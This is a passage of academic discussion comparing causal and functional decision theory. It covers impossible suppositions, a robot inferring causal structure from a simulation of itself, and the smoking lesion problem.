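Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT also requires an impossible supposition, because the CDT agent imagines a different act while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees, saying that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision function returning "one box", and that most versions of CDT need nothing impossible. Demski also argued that the two theories are alike in this respect, reasoning that physics is itself mathematics, so supposing a different physical event means supposing different mathematics. Another commenter answered that one can take a mathematical description of a physical system, change the system's state at a given moment, and calculate what follows. Demski then withdrew the argument.

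Demski also doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. But he concedes that a robot which learned FDT's arrows this way would do so by accident rather than on principle. If the robot let a coin choose some of its moves and the simulation had no access to the coin, their moves would stop matching, and the robot would learn the causal theorist's graph instead.

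The lack of a test is a bigger problem for FDT's treatment of predictors than for its treatment of the lesion. To take one box, the agent must add an arrow to her model that no experiment can fully support. To smoke, she only has to leave an arrow out. The payment experiment gives her a reason to do so, since the same people get cancer whatever the researchers persuade them to decide. A critic could still claim that the lesion depends on F in a way that payments would not reveal, but would need to give a reason to think so.
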